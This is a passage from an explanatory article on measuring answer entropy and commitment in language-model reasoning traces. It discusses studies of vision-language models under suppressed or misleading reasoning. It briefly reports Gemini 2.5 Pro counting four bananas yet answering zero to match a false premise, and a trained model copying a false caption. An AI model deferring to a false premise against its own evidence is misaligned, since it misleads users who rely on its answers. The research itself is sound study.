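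Zhao and colleagues couldn't write the start of the trace for commercial models, so they firmly instructed the model to begin with the misleading sentences. The model could ignore that instruction, which also puts the misleading text in the prompt and so blurs the distinction between the two versions.

The analyst also has to decide when to read the answer. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) inserted a sentence at 90 points where a small reasoning model already had the right answer to a maths problem. The sentence claimed an earlier error and named a wrong answer. When they forced an answer immediately, it was right 32.2% of the time and matched the inserted answer 64.4% of the time. When they let the model continue reasoning, its final answer was right 93.6% of the time, against 94.4% without the insertion. The immediate answers mostly showed the model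 repeating what the text had just stated, and the inserted error rarely persisted after further reasoning. Analysts who test misleading text should therefore report which of the two answers they measured, and preferably both.

The last condition adds a correction, such as "but I think" after the misleading sentences in the trace or "but I could be wrong" after the caption. If this restores the model's usual answer, the model could still do the task, and the misleading text had only displaced the answer. But the correction may also cue the model to reject whatever came before it. Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding the same words to text that named the right answer, and accuracy fell. Experiments that use corrections therefore need this control too.

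They also tried a dummy caption, "This is an image.", which adds words but no information. Accuracy barely changed, so the extra text alone didn't explain the effect of the misleading captions. A study of entropy needs to repeat this check by measuring entropy, because entropy can change while the leading answer stays the same.

### What to keep the same

Every condition should use the same questions, keep the options in the same order, and end in the same answer phrase. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) show how to do this with prompts alone in *Multiple Choice Questions*. One prompt asked for only the letter and the other asked for at least three steps of reasoning first, but both required the letter in the same short data format and included the same worked example. The text immediately around the letter was therefore the same whether or not the model had reasoned.

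The analyst should use a paired comparison, subtracting one reading from the other for each question before averaging. If entropies range from 0.1 to 1.9 bits across questions and suppressing the trace adds 0.2 bits to nearly every one, the paired differences show the increase clearly, whereas a comparison of two separate sets of questions could easily miss it. Fu and colleagues used paired tests and also repeated part of their analysis on the questions where both prompts led to the same option. This separates a change in confidence from a change in answer, but it can't replace the full comparison because it drops the questions where reasoning changed the answer.

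The test needs several wordings of the suppression text because changing one sentence can change the result. Ariel and colleagues found that rewording only the request for a final answer changed which model gained more from reasoning in 13% of model pairs on GSM8K. The same rewordings did so in 1% of pairs when the researchers wrote the opening of the answer themselves.

To put an interval around an average difference, the analyst can draw questions at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, keep all the readings for each question drawn, and recompute the average difference. After this is repeated a few thousand times, the middle 95% of the results is the interval. Drawing whole questions instead of individual traces matters because traces for the same question tend to behave alike. Zhou and colleagues ran eight traces on each of 367 problems and counted the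 traces that had a right answer early on and lost it. Ten problems produced 40% of those cases. Treating all 2,936 traces as independent would make the interval too narrow.

An interval computed by resampling doesn't reflect how much the result depends on the choice of condition. Ariel and colleagues measured how much reasoning improved the accuracy of Qwen4-Max, a commercial model with its reasoning mode off, on competition maths. The gain was 2.7 points over requested direct answers (interval 1.5 to 3.9) and 16.0 points over forced ones (interval 12.5 to 19.5). Both intervals are fairly narrow but far apart, so reporting only one would give a false sense of precision.

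### Why suppression can raise entropy without removing useful reasoning

Suppose that entropy is 0.2 bits after a normal trace and 1.1 bits after an empty one. The missing reasoning may not account for the whole 0.9-bit difference, because an empty trace also gives the model a kind of text that was rare or absent in its training data. A model's predictions are often more spread out in unfamiliar text, so entropy could rise even on a question that needs no reasoning.

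The yes/no questions in Lei and colleagues' study give some evidence that the form of the prompt matters by itself. With the instruction to answer without reasoning, almost no responses contained visible reasoning, and the four models that went through every condition averaged about 84% accuracy. When the researchers instead wrote the start of the answer for the model, accuracy fell to about 75%. A loss of written reasoning can hardly explain this drop, since there was almost none left to remove. Formatting may explain part of it, because some models left the answer box empty or unclosed. A prompt change that lowers accuracy this much could also change the probabilities the model assigns to its answers.

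Questions that need no reasoning, such as "Which of these options is the word *cat*?", can help estimate the effect. If an empty trace also makes the model much less certain on these, much of the rise in entropy on other questions probably comes from the prompt. Margins suit this check better than entropies, which barely change when the model is nearly certain. If the unfamiliar prompt halved a margin of 12 on a trivial two-option question, the entropy would stay close to zero, and the prompt would wrongly appear to have little effect. It also helps to check the total probability of the valid options.

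These checks can make an effect of the prompt more or less plausible, but they can't remove it. Ariel and colleagues note that neither of their two baselines isolates the effect of reasoning.

### Three questions, worked through

The example below is invented. A model answers three questions, each with four options, first with an empty reasoning trace and then with a normal one. The number beside each answer is the probability the model assigned to it.

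| Question | Empty trace | Entropy | Normal trace | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which planet is closest to the Sun? | Mercury, 0.97 | 0.24 bits | Mercury, 0.97 | 0.24 bits |
| 2. What is 17 × 24 + 13? | 421, 0.40 | 1.85 bits | 421, 0.97 | 0.24 bits |
| 3. A price rises by 20%, then falls by 20%. How does it compare with the original? | The same, 0.97 | 0.24 bits | 4% lower, 0.97 | 0.24 bits |

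In question 2, the other options have probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 with the empty trace. In every other cell, the three remaining options have 0.01 each.

Average entropy falls from 0.78 bits to 0.24, and all of the fall comes from question 2. Questions 1 and 3 have identical entropies. The trace made no difference on question 1, but on question 3 the model went from a confident wrong answer to a confident right one. An analyst who recorded only entropy would conclude that reasoning mattered only on question 2, and would miss that the answer depended on it on at least question 3 as well.

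This isn't a quirk of the example. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, prove that with two or more possible answers, even a complete series of entropy readings doesn't determine which answers held the probability. The leading answer therefore belongs beside each entropy. A single number for the size of the change is useful too, and they use total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability:

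TV = ½ Σ |p(after) − p(before)|

The shift is 0 for question 1, 0.57 for question 2 and 0.96 for question 3, so it is largest for the question where entropy did not change.

### What each pattern could mean

Each pattern has an obvious interpretation and at least one rival.

| Without a trace | After a trace | Leading answer | Obvious interpretation | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low entropy | Low entropy | Same | The model had settled without the trace | Easy or memorised question; bias towards one letter; the trace reached the same answer by its own route |
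| High | Low | Same or different | The trace settled the answer | The unfamiliar prompt raised the first reading; the model copied an answer stated in the trace |
| Low | Low | Different | The trace changed the answer | The suppression text favoured an option; most other traces would have led back to the first answer |
| High | High | Same or different | The model never settled | Ambiguous or very hard question; reading taken at the wrong token |
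| Low | High | Same or different | The trace raised doubts | A token limit cut the trace short; the answer phrase fits badly after a trace |

When entropy is low both times and the answer stays the same, the analyst should first rule out that the question was easy or that the model had memorised the answer. The model in the example doesn't need to reason about Mercury, so its behaviour there is weak evidence of how it handles questions that do need reasoning. A set made up mostly of easy or memorised questions would make any model look as if it ignored its traces. If a question may have been in the training data, the analyst can change its numbers or names so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. If the model still gives the old answer with low entropy, it was probably recalling that answer.

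The trace may also have been enough to produce the answer by itself, even though the model didn't need it. Starting the trace with a misleading statement can help test this. If the answer follows that statement, text in the trace can override whatever the model had settled on, but this doesn't show that the model's own, unaltered trace changed the answer. If the answer doesn't follow it, researchers need to read the trace to see whether the model corrected the statement in writing or simply printed an answer that contradicts it.

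Apart from the unfamiliar prompt, the main alternative explanation for the high-then-low pattern is copying. A trace often ends with something like "so the answer is 421", and almost any model would give 421 a high probability after that sentence, whatever came before it. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, fed shortened traces back to models and found that between a quarter and a half of the resulting accuracy came from answers restated in the trace. To check for copying, an analyst can delete the sentences that state the answer and measure entropy again. If entropy stays low, the remaining working points to the answer. If it rises sharply, much of the apparent certainty came from the stated conclusion.

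*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) shows formally that even a genuine fall in a model's answer entropy can occur without any average rise in the probability of a correct answer.

A changed answer, as in question 3, is the clearest sign that something in the second condition mattered. But one trace is only one sample, and if nineteen out of twenty traces would have led the model back to "the same", the trace behind the table was a fluke. Only sampling more traces can settle this. It also measures how much the answer varies between traces, which no reading within one trace can show.

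### How many bits the trace carries

A model that samples a trace before it answers has a different answer distribution after each trace. To get its overall distribution for a question, one has to average over the traces it might write. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) gives the formula, with x for the question, z for a trace and y for an answer:

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) · P(y | x, z), over every trace z

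This is the pooled distribution, and its entropy has an exact relation to the entropies within the traces:

average entropy after reasoning = entropy of the pooled answers − I(answer; trace)

The last term is the mutual information between the answer and the trace. It is the average number of bits by which knowing the trace reduces uncertainty about the answer, and it can't be negative.

Suppose that a model writes ten traces for a two-option question. After five of them it gives A a probability of 99%, and after the other five it gives B 99%. The entropy within each trace is

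−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits

so every single reading makes the model look almost certain. But the pooled probability of A is (5 × 0.99 + 5 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.5, and the pooled entropy is 1 bit. The traces therefore carry about 0.92 bits of information about the answer. The model is certain once it has written a trace, but which answer it is certain of depends almost entirely on which trace it happened to write.

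The entropy of a forced answer after an empty trace is not a reliable substitute for the pooled entropy, though it needs only one pass instead of ten traces. The model computes the forced answer from a different text, so its distribution need not match the pooled one. In the ten-trace example, the forced answer could be 50% A, 97% A or 99.5% A. With 97%, its entropy is 0.19 bits, and subtracting the 0.08 bits within traces gives 0.11, far below the true 0.92. With 99.5%, its entropy is 0.05 bits, and the subtraction gives a negative number, which can't be an amount of information.

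*Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (Guo, 2025) starts from the correct identity but makes this substitution in practice. Each entropy curve starts from the question with no reasoning after it, so the drop from that point isn't the information in the trace, although the curve still shows how the readings change. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B wrote the traces, but the probabilities came from Qwen3-8B, so the curves describe Qwen3-8B's uncertainty as it reads other models' work.

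The forced and pooled distributions would agree if the model's first answer already accounted for everything it might find by reasoning. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests rationality with a version of this condition, which requires beliefs after reasoning to equal, on average, the belief before it. Models can fail such a test. Zhou and colleagues give a simple example in which the two quantities differ. Two traces each have an even chance of ending in the right answer, but if the model had to answer immediately, it would be right 75% of the time in one and 25% in the other.

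The mutual information term measures how much the answer depends on differences between traces, so it misses whatever all the traces have in common. Suppose that on question 2 every trace works out the sum correctly and ends with 421 at 99%. The pooled distribution is then the same as each trace's distribution, so the mutual information is zero, even though the model could barely guess the answer without a trace. The comparison with an empty trace can detect that shared contribution, subject to the doubts about unfamiliar prompts. A careful test reports both comparisons, because they measure different things.

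Sampling settings affect the pooled entropy. If the model always picks the most probable token, it writes the same trace every time, and the information is necessarily zero. Zhao and colleagues used a temperature of 0.01, which is close to this, so their readings after reasoning effectively describe one trace per question. Small samples also make the pooled entropy too low on average. If the model in the ten-trace example splits evenly between A and B in the long run, ten traces will divide five to five only about a quarter of the time, and the pooled entropy will average about 0.93 bits instead of 1.

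## A worked case: five vision-language models with reasoning on and off

Zhao and colleagues ran most of these conditions on one set of models and questions, and measured entropy as well as accuracy. Their study, posted in February 2026 and revised in May, mainly examines how easily misleading text throws off vision-language models. The abstract of the version at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, contains no claim about entropy. Some of the entropy numbers can't be taken at face value, although they seem to show that reasoning makes a model far more certain of its answer.

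### The models and the questions

All five models started as Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct and differ in their later training. SpaceR's training rewarded spatial reasoning and taught the model to lay out an imagined map of the objects. Video-R1 was trained on images and video with a method designed to improve its reasoning about time. Vision-R1 was trained on about 200,000 reasoning traces made with the help of DeepSeek-R1, then with reinforcement learning that discouraged overlong reasoning. VLAA-Thinker was also trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, which were filtered first. ViGoRL-Spatial's training tied steps of the reasoning to coordinates in the image.

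The main benchmarks test spatial understanding. 3DSRBench covers the height, location and orientation of objects in three dimensions. CV-Bench has 2,638 questions on counting, relative position, depth and distance. Spatial-MM has about 2,000 multiple-choice questions about where objects are or which way they face, plus about 310 open-ended questions that take at least two steps. WhatsUp asks how objects are placed relative to each other, such as "Where is the cat relative to the sofa?" Many of these questions depend more on seeing the image accurately than on a chain of deductions, so a written trace may add little.

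With the normal prompt, the model writes its own reasoning trace. Zhao and colleagues suppress reasoning in a condition they call Stop-Think. Wrong-Think starts the trace with a false statement, and Wrong-Caption puts the false statement in the prompt.

### Entropy rose every time, while accuracy hardly moved

*Supplementary Material for On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) lists answer-token entropy for four benchmarks. Each arrow goes from the result with the normal prompt to the result with Stop-Think.

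| Benchmark | SpaceR | Video-R1 | Vision-R1 | VLAA-Thinker | ViGoRL-Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DSRBench | 10.80 → 11.56 | 0.26 → 3.05 | 0.000024 → 0.10 | 0.039 → 1.15 | 0.27 → 0.91 |
| CV-Bench | 10.86 → 11.51 | 0.15 → 4.13 | 0.00034 → 0.041 | 0.019 → 1.14 | 0.29 → 0.62 |
| Spatial-MM, multiple choice | 10.89 → 11.51 | 0.12 → 4.62 | 0.00018 → 0.053 | 0.0045 → 1.06 | 0.20 → 0.70 |
| WhatsUp | 10.86 → 11.51 | 0.044 → 3.73 | 0.00029 → 0.011 | 0.033 → 1.01 | 0.21 → 0.53 |

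Entropy rose in all 20 pairings of model and benchmark. On 3DSRBench it rose about 4,000-fold for Vision-R1 and about 12-fold for Video-R1, but each model's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

Even after the 4,000-fold rise, an entropy of 0.10 is very low. If the unit is bits and only two tokens compete, the favourite has almost 99% of the probability. Vision-R1 was therefore nearly certain with or without a trace, which makes it the best candidate in the study for a model that doesn't need its trace to settle on an answer. But 0.10 is an average, so it could hide uncertainty on some questions. For example, 95% of the questions could have had zero entropy and the rest 2 bits. And because Vision-R1's training discouraged long reasoning, a nearly empty trace may have been less unfamiliar to it than to the other models.

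Zhao and colleagues also ran Stop-Think on three broader benchmarks, for which they give accuracy but not entropy. MMBench tests general image understanding, MME-RealWorld-Lite covers everyday scenes, and V\*-Bench focuses on fine details.

| Accuracy, % | SpaceR | Video-R1 | Vision-R1 | VLAA-Thinker | ViGoRL-Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 86.7 → 86.3 | 85.8 → 85.2 | 82.8 → 85.6 | 86.4 → 86.5 | 80.0 → 81.7 |
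| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 41.7 → 42.8 | 39.0 → 36.4 | 47.7 → 51.9 | 43.6 → 37.2 | 44.4 → 48.2 |
| V\*-Bench | 59.2 → 62.3 | 54.5 → 48.7 | 80.6 → 78.0 | 63.4 → 63.4 | 77.0 → 79.1 |

Suppressing the trace raised accuracy in eight of these 15 pairings, lowered it in six and left it unchanged in one. Some of the changes amount to only a few questions. SpaceR's gain of 3.1 points on V\*-Bench, for example, comes from six of 191. Video-R1 was the only model to lose accuracy on all three benchmarks, and it had the largest rises in entropy on the spatial benchmarks. This weakly suggests that its traces mattered more, but it is only one model, and the accuracy and entropy results come from different sets of questions.

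Accuracy can stay the same with reasoning on and off even if reasoning changes many individual answers, so stable accuracy doesn't establish that the models had settled on their answers before reasoning or that the traces had no effect on them. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right in both conditions. It could get the same 60 right each time, or the two sets could share as few as 20 questions, in which case the trace changed 40 answers from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right. An analyst has to count how many individual answers changed to tell these cases apart.

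A fall in entropy at constant accuracy also doesn't prove that reasoning made the models overconfident. Suppose the probability of a model's top answer rises from 0.60 to 0.97 with a reasoning trace. If the model is right 60% of the time in both conditions, the trace made it overconfident, but if it is right 97% of the time in both, the trace corrected its underconfidence. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing confidence with accuracy in each condition, which entropy alone doesn't do.

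### SpaceR's impossible-looking entropy

SpaceR's entropy of 10.80 on 3DSRBench is hard to believe. The table gives no unit, but this would be as uncertain as choosing evenly among about 49,000 tokens if the unit is nats, or about 1,800 if it is bits. Qwen2.5's vocabulary has roughly 152,000 tokens, so the highest possible entropy at one position is about 11.9 nats. If the unit is nats, SpaceR's 11.56 under Stop-Think would mean that it was picking its answer almost at random from the whole vocabulary.

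Its behaviour doesn't look like that. With the normal prompt, SpaceR scored 86.7% on MMBench, the highest of the five models. When Zhao and colleagues added an "I'm not sure" option to the questions, SpaceR chose it 6.3% of the time with the normal prompt, less often than ViGoRL-Spatial at 8.1%. They observe that SpaceR "remains high-entropy throughout" but don't explain why.

The 10.8 figure may be the sum of several tokens' entropies. The table covers "the answer tokens", and Zhao and colleagues don't specify whether they summed or averaged the entropies. But even if 10.8 were a sum over five tokens, the average would be more than 2 units per token, which is high for a model that has just finished reasoning and usually answers correctly.

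The distribution may also really be that flat. If so, the relation between full-vocabulary and option-restricted entropy means the option letters can hold at most about 15% of the probability if the unit is nats, or 45% if it is bits. SpaceR could still print the right letter, since the sampling temperature was 0.01 and the letter only needs to be more probable than any other single token. But reinforcement learning usually concentrates a model's probabilities, so it would be odd for SpaceR to spread most of them over tens of thousands of irrelevant tokens.

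An error seems more likely, such as reading from the wrong position or converting the scores incorrectly, though the published material isn't enough to confirm this. Until someone reproduces the number, SpaceR's rise from 10.80 to 11.56 shouldn't count as evidence about reasoning, and anyone averaging entropy across the five models should leave SpaceR out.

Video-R1's numbers are less extreme, but they are also too high to come only from uncertainty between options. That uncertainty can produce at most 2 bits of entropy with four options and about 2.6 with six, while Video-R1's entropy ranged from 3.05 to 4.62 under Stop-Think. Some of it must therefore come from tokens other than the option letters. After a ready-made trace, the model might have split its probability between opening the answer with a tag, writing a bracket, spelling out the option and starting to reason again. Interpreting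 3.05 as doubt about which option is right would badly overstate the effect of the missing trace.

### What happens when only the letters count

Zhao and colleagues' second analysis avoids part of this problem. They computed option-restricted entropy, which they call letter entropy, and the probability of the correct letter after rescaling. Letter entropy was much lower than entropy over the whole vocabulary. The axis of SpaceR's chart goes only a little past 0.4, compared with values near 11 over the whole vocabulary. Stop-Think still produced the highest entropy in every model. The probability of the correct letter stayed close to its normal level, especially in SpaceR, ViGoRL-Spatial and Video-R1.

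They interpret this result in two incompatible ways. In their comments on the table, they write that reasoning sharpens the models' confidence, which fits the data if the normal readings come after a trace. In their comments on the letters, they write that the high entropy under Stop-Think shows that explicitly "thinking" before answering makes models "more cautious", and that the additional reasoning softens the distribution. But Stop-Think is the condition without the model's own reasoning, so the claim about caution has the comparison backwards. The charts show that the models were *less* certain when they could not write their own trace.

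Even that conclusion depends on where Zhao and colleagues measured the letters' probabilities. They write that they did so at "the first generated token". With the normal prompt, that token is part of the trace, so if they meant the phrase literally, they measured the probabilities before any reasoning. Under Wrong-Think, the first generated token continues the trace. Under Stop-Think, the trace is already complete, so the token probably begins the answer or the tag around it. In all three cases, the model would not yet have written any reasoning for the question, so a difference between the measurements would mostly reflect the different text before that token.

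They may instead have meant the first token of the answer, which would make the comparison sensible, but their sample outputs show another problem. VLAA-Thinker answered one question with "(B) white boat", ViGoRL-Spatial answered another with "books", and Vision-R1 wrote "Final Answer: B". The first tokens of these answers are probably a bracket, a noun and the word "Final", respectively. At any of those positions, the answer letters would have only a tiny share of the total probability, and rescaling it would make it look like a firm preference. Using the same answer phrase in every condition would have avoided this.

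If the letter readings are sound, they provide the study's best evidence of overconfidence. In the charts, Vision-R1's letter entropy appears to average less than 0.06 in every condition, so the model must have given its most probable letter more than 95% of the probability on average. Yet the correct letter's average probability was below 80%. In a calibrated model this confident, the two averages would be close. Vision-R1 looks overconfident both with and without the trace, which suggests that the trace wasn't the only source of the problem.

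### Confidently misled

Misleading text also raised letter entropy above its normal level, but the more important change was the shift in probability from the correct letter to a wrong one. Under Wrong-Think, the probability of the correct letter fell close to zero in VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, while their entropy changed only moderately. Zhao and colleagues describe these models as "confidently misled". Entropy alone would have shown somewhat more doubt, but not the switch to a wrong answer.

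The test with the "I'm not sure" option supports the same conclusion. If misleading text mainly made the models uncertain, they should have chosen that option more often under Wrong-Think than with the normal prompt. Vision-R1's rate barely changed, from 0.6% to 0.7%, and SpaceR's fell from 6.3% to 3.4%. Under Stop-Think, Video-R1's rate more than doubled, from 5.4% to 11.9%, which suggests that at least some of its extra entropy reflected real uncertainty. The rates vary widely between datasets, so small differences in these averages mean little.

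Adding "but" after the false sentence moved much of the probability back to the correct letter, often almost to its normal level. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models still "know" the answer. But their test with true statements suggested that part of the recovery may come from "but" acting as a cue to reject the sentence before it, and on a two-option question, rejecting the false option leaves only the correct one.

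A model can also read the image correctly and still give a wrong answer under Wrong-Caption. In one example, the prompt stated that an image contained zero bananas. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro counted four bananas in its trace, reasoned that the question was probably a test of whether it would accept the user's premise, and answered zero. Overall, Gemini and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, all from 2025, resisted misleading text better than the open models, and their traces and answers agreed more often.

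Zhao and colleagues also used another model, Qwen3-32B, to check whether each trace agreed with its answer. It found that many correct answers under Wrong-Think contradicted their traces. In one case, SpaceR continued a false opening and concluded that some yellow apples were at the top of the image, then gave the correct answer, "bottom right", which therefore didn't come from the trace's conclusion. The models that best resisted misleading text contradicted their traces most often, even with the normal prompt.

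The judge seems fairly reliable. On 600 examples, its verdict matched the majority of three human annotators 91.8% of the time. It was stricter than they were, flagging 41 outputs that they considered consistent and missing eight that they considered inconsistent. These contradictions are more direct evidence than the entropy readings that an answer can be independent of the trace before it, but the clearest contradictions come from traces whose openings the experimenters wrote.

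### Predicting which answers survive

Zhao and colleagues then asked whether a model's certainty with the normal prompt predicts which questions it will get right with an altered one. They compared two predictors, low letter entropy and the probability of the correct letter. Each cell below gives their AUROCs in that order.

| Altered prompt | SpaceR | Video-R1 | Vision-R1 | VLAA-Thinker | ViGoRL-Spatial |
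|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-Think | 0.732 / 0.958 | 0.740 / 0.881 | 0.565 / 0.818 | 0.653 / 0.731 | 0.727 / 0.899 |
| Wrong-Think | 0.778 / 0.945 | 0.814 / 0.883 | 0.657 / 0.637 | 0.605 / 0.611 | 0.751 / 0.805 |
| Wrong-Caption | 0.638 / 0.722 | 0.710 / 0.732 | 0.487 / 0.653 | 0.594 / 0.635 | 0.590 / 0.670 |

The probability of the correct letter did better than the entropy in 14 of the 15 comparisons, and Zhao and colleagues call it the more precise signal of "robust knowledge". But the comparison is uneven, because that probability requires the answer key. Someone asking a model a new question doesn't have the key, so they can compute only the entropy.

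The answer key probably explains most of the gap. For example, a model might answer two questions with two options each, giving 0.95 to the right answer on the first and 0.95 to the wrong answer on the second, and repeat both answers when the trace is suppressed. The entropy is 0.29 bits both times, so it can't predict which answer will be right. The probability of the correct letter is 0.95 on the first question and 0.05 on the second, so it predicts perfectly, but only because calculating it requires knowing which answer is right.

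Zhao and colleagues describe the task as separating questions where the model "remains correct" from those where it gives in, which suggests that they used only questions it had answered correctly with the normal prompt. If so, the large gaps are puzzling, because when the correct letter is also the most probable one, its probability and the entropy contain nearly the same information, and on a two-option question they rank the cases identically. A gap of 0.732 against 0.958 suggests that the analysis also included many questions where the most probable letter was wrong. A fairer comparison would keep only the questions where the most probable letter was correct, or replace the probability of the correct letter with that of the most probable letter, which needs no answer key.

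On that reading, SpaceR's 0.958 means that the questions on which the model favoured the right letter with the normal prompt were mostly the ones it got right without a reasoning trace. This would be expected if SpaceR gave largely the same answers in both conditions, and it makes large-scale swapping of right and wrong answers unlikely for this model. The evidence is indirect, however, and a count of changed answers would be better.

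Entropy alone was a modest predictor, with an AUROC ranging from 0.487, slightly worse than chance, to 0.814. It did worst with misleading captions. A developer could use it to send doubtful answers from Video-R1 or SpaceR to a human, but it would be nearly useless for identifying which of Vision-R1's answers a false caption could change.

From these results, Zhao and colleagues sort the models into two groups. They describe SpaceR, ViGoRL-Spatial and Video-R1 as "stubborn experts", which ignore misleading reasoning when they have a strong grasp of the image, and VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1 as having "brittle" confidence. This grouping may not hold on other tasks. In another test, they asked four of the models to draw a box around a described object after a false hint about which side of the image it was on. SpaceR had been the most stubborn model on multiple-choice questions, but it was the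 easiest to mislead here. When the hint came at the start of the trace, SpaceR's boxes lost 80% of their overlap with the correct region, compared with 11% for Vision-R1's.

### Entropy falls during training

To see how these habits arise, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning and tested it at several points during training. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer in the required format, 0.1 for the format alone and 0 otherwise. The basic training set had 32,000 spatial questions and 15,000 counting questions. Another run added 2,100 geometry problems. A further run used this larger set and also gave the model a caption or an opening for its reasoning trace in 40% of cases, half of them true and half false.

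Letter entropy on correct answers fell steadily in every run. It stayed higher under Stop-Think and Wrong-Think than with the normal prompt, but it fell under both of them too, even though no run included Stop-Think examples. Under Stop-Think, the model therefore became more certain, while its accuracy rose only modestly and with ups and downs.

This looks like growing overconfidence, but it's hard to be sure because the curve covers only correct answers. A model that is learning the task should become more certain of the answers it gets right. Falling entropy on its wrong answers would be worrying, but this curve doesn't include them. The runs also varied a lot with the random seed, sometimes more than with the choice of training data, so the exact shape of any single curve is weak evidence.

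Agreement between trace and answer tended to decline over the same period, while accuracy rose. Zhao and colleagues tried to prevent this by rewarding a correct answer only when the trace supported it. This reward kept trace and answer aligned, but when they combined it with the true and false captions, the model learned to copy whatever text it was given. Shown a picture of carrot sticks with a caption that called them celery, it wrote a one-sentence trace repeating the caption and answered "celery sticks".

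## Finding the point in a reasoning trace where the answer settles

To find where the answer settles, an analyst takes readings at points along the trace and looks for the point after which the answer stays the same. Together, the readings form the trace's confidence trajectory. They are needed because comparing only the readings from before and after the trace can show that the answer changed, but not when.

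### Cutting the trace and forcing an answer

The procedure has six steps:

1. Let the model write a full trace and answer, and save both.
2. Split the trace into pieces, such as sentences.
3. Make a series of shortened traces: an empty one, one with only the first piece, one with the first two, and so on up to the full trace.
4. Close each shortened trace with the model's own end-of-reasoning marker, and add the same answer phrase every time.
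5. Record the probability of each possible answer at the next position.
6. Find the earliest cut from which the leading answer matches the final answer at every later cut too.

Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 + 13, and the options are 421, 408, 397 and 434. The readings below are invented.

| Last sentence kept | Leading answer | Probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 421 | 0.40 | 1.85 bits |
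| "17 × 24 is 17 × 20 plus 17 × 4." | 421 | 0.40 | 1.85 bits |
| "That is 340 + 68 = 408." | 408 | 0.97 | 0.24 bits |
| "Adding 13 gives 421." | 421 | 0.97 | 0.24 bits |
| "Check: 408 ÷ 17 = 24." | 421 | 0.97 | 0.24 bits |

Entropy reaches its lowest value after the second sentence, when the model favours 408, a number it has just written. The answer settles one sentence later, so entropy alone would place the settling point too early.

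Cutting the trace into smaller pieces locates the point more precisely but requires more readings. Scalena and colleagues cut after every sentence, so a trace of 200 sentences needs 201 readings, while Boppana and colleagues cut after every paragraph. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) took only five readings per trace from the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of its length. On 33.8% of the questions the model got wrong, the wrong option had taken a lasting lead by the halfway point. With readings this far apart, an answer that settled at 26% of the trace looks the same as one that settled at 50%. The measure also sets no minimum margin, so an option that led by 30% to 28% would count as settled.

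Inserting an end-of-reasoning marker doesn't always make a model stop reasoning and answer. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) inserted the marker into unfinished traces and let four reasoning models continue. The models sometimes kept reasoning where the answer should have been and wrote another end marker later. QwQ-32B did this in 34% of runs with one method of choosing the cut and 23% with another, averaged over five benchmarks. Qwen3-14B did it in less than 3% of runs with both methods. One model, examined more closely on maths problems, never did it when it ended its own trace, but the rate reached about 40% when the cut removed more than nine-tenths of the reasoning.

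The problem is therefore worst at the earliest cuts, which matter most for detecting early commitment. If the analyst lets the model write freely after the marker, an answer credited to the first tenth of a trace may depend on hundreds of further tokens of reasoning. Adding an answer phrase and reading the next token prevents this. The total probability of the valid answers is still worth checking, because it will be low if the model was about to continue reasoning.

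### Commitment time and lead

Zhang and colleagues give exact definitions for questions with a fixed set of answers. The *answer onset* is the first token at which a simple program reading the text can tell what the answer is. The *commitment time* is the earliest token before the onset at which the eventual answer leads by at least a set margin and never loses the lead afterwards. The *lead* is the number of tokens between them:

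lead = answer onset − commitment time

The margin for yes/no questions is again 2 in log-odds, or a probability of about 88%. Suppose the readings at six successive tokens are +2.4, −0.6, −1.5, −2.3, −1.7 and −5.0, where positive numbers favour "yes", and the model writes "no" at the seventh. The first reading exceeds the margin but favours "yes". The next two favour "no" but fall short of the margin. Commitment comes at the fourth token, so the lead is three tokens. The weaker reading at the fifth token doesn't change this, because it still favours "no".

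They tested this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct with deliberately simple tasks. In the main task, the model filled in a five-line template with two partial sums, their total, the word "even" or "odd", and a yes or no answer to whether the total was even. In other versions, they reworded the template, replaced yes and no with "affirmative" and "negative", or had the model judge whether one sum was larger than another. They later repeated the experiment with stricter templates.

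| Task | Mean answer onset, tokens | Mean lead, tokens | Mean lead with stricter templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the total even? | 43.1 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| Same, reworded template | 53.8 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Same, different answer words | 41.3 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Is one sum larger? | 36.6 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

Raising the threshold to 8, a probability of 99.97%, still left average leads of 14 to 21 tokens in the main experiment, so the choice of threshold doesn't explain the leads. But they shrank with stricter templates, which shows that their length depends heavily on the layout of the response. In the main template, the model writes "even" or "odd" on the line just before the verdict, and that word almost completely determines the verdict. If the stricter templates kept this line, a lead of three or four tokens may just be the distance between that word and the verdict.

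The comparison task gives better evidence of early settling. In the main experiment, the model typically settled about five tokens into its response, when it had barely begun the additions. This is plausible because you can often see which sum is larger by glancing at the numbers, whereas finding the parity requires every number. The model was right on 84% of these questions, compared with 100% in the other versions.

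To find where the answer settles, a researcher can cut the trace at different points and either read the answer probabilities at each cut or sample several continuations at random and check whether they reach the same answer. Continuing the trace with greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable token, proves nothing if the original trace was generated the same way. Restarted from any cut, the model picks the same tokens again and reproduces the rest of the trace exactly. The answer would therefore look settled from the first token, even if it depended on a calculation in the last line.

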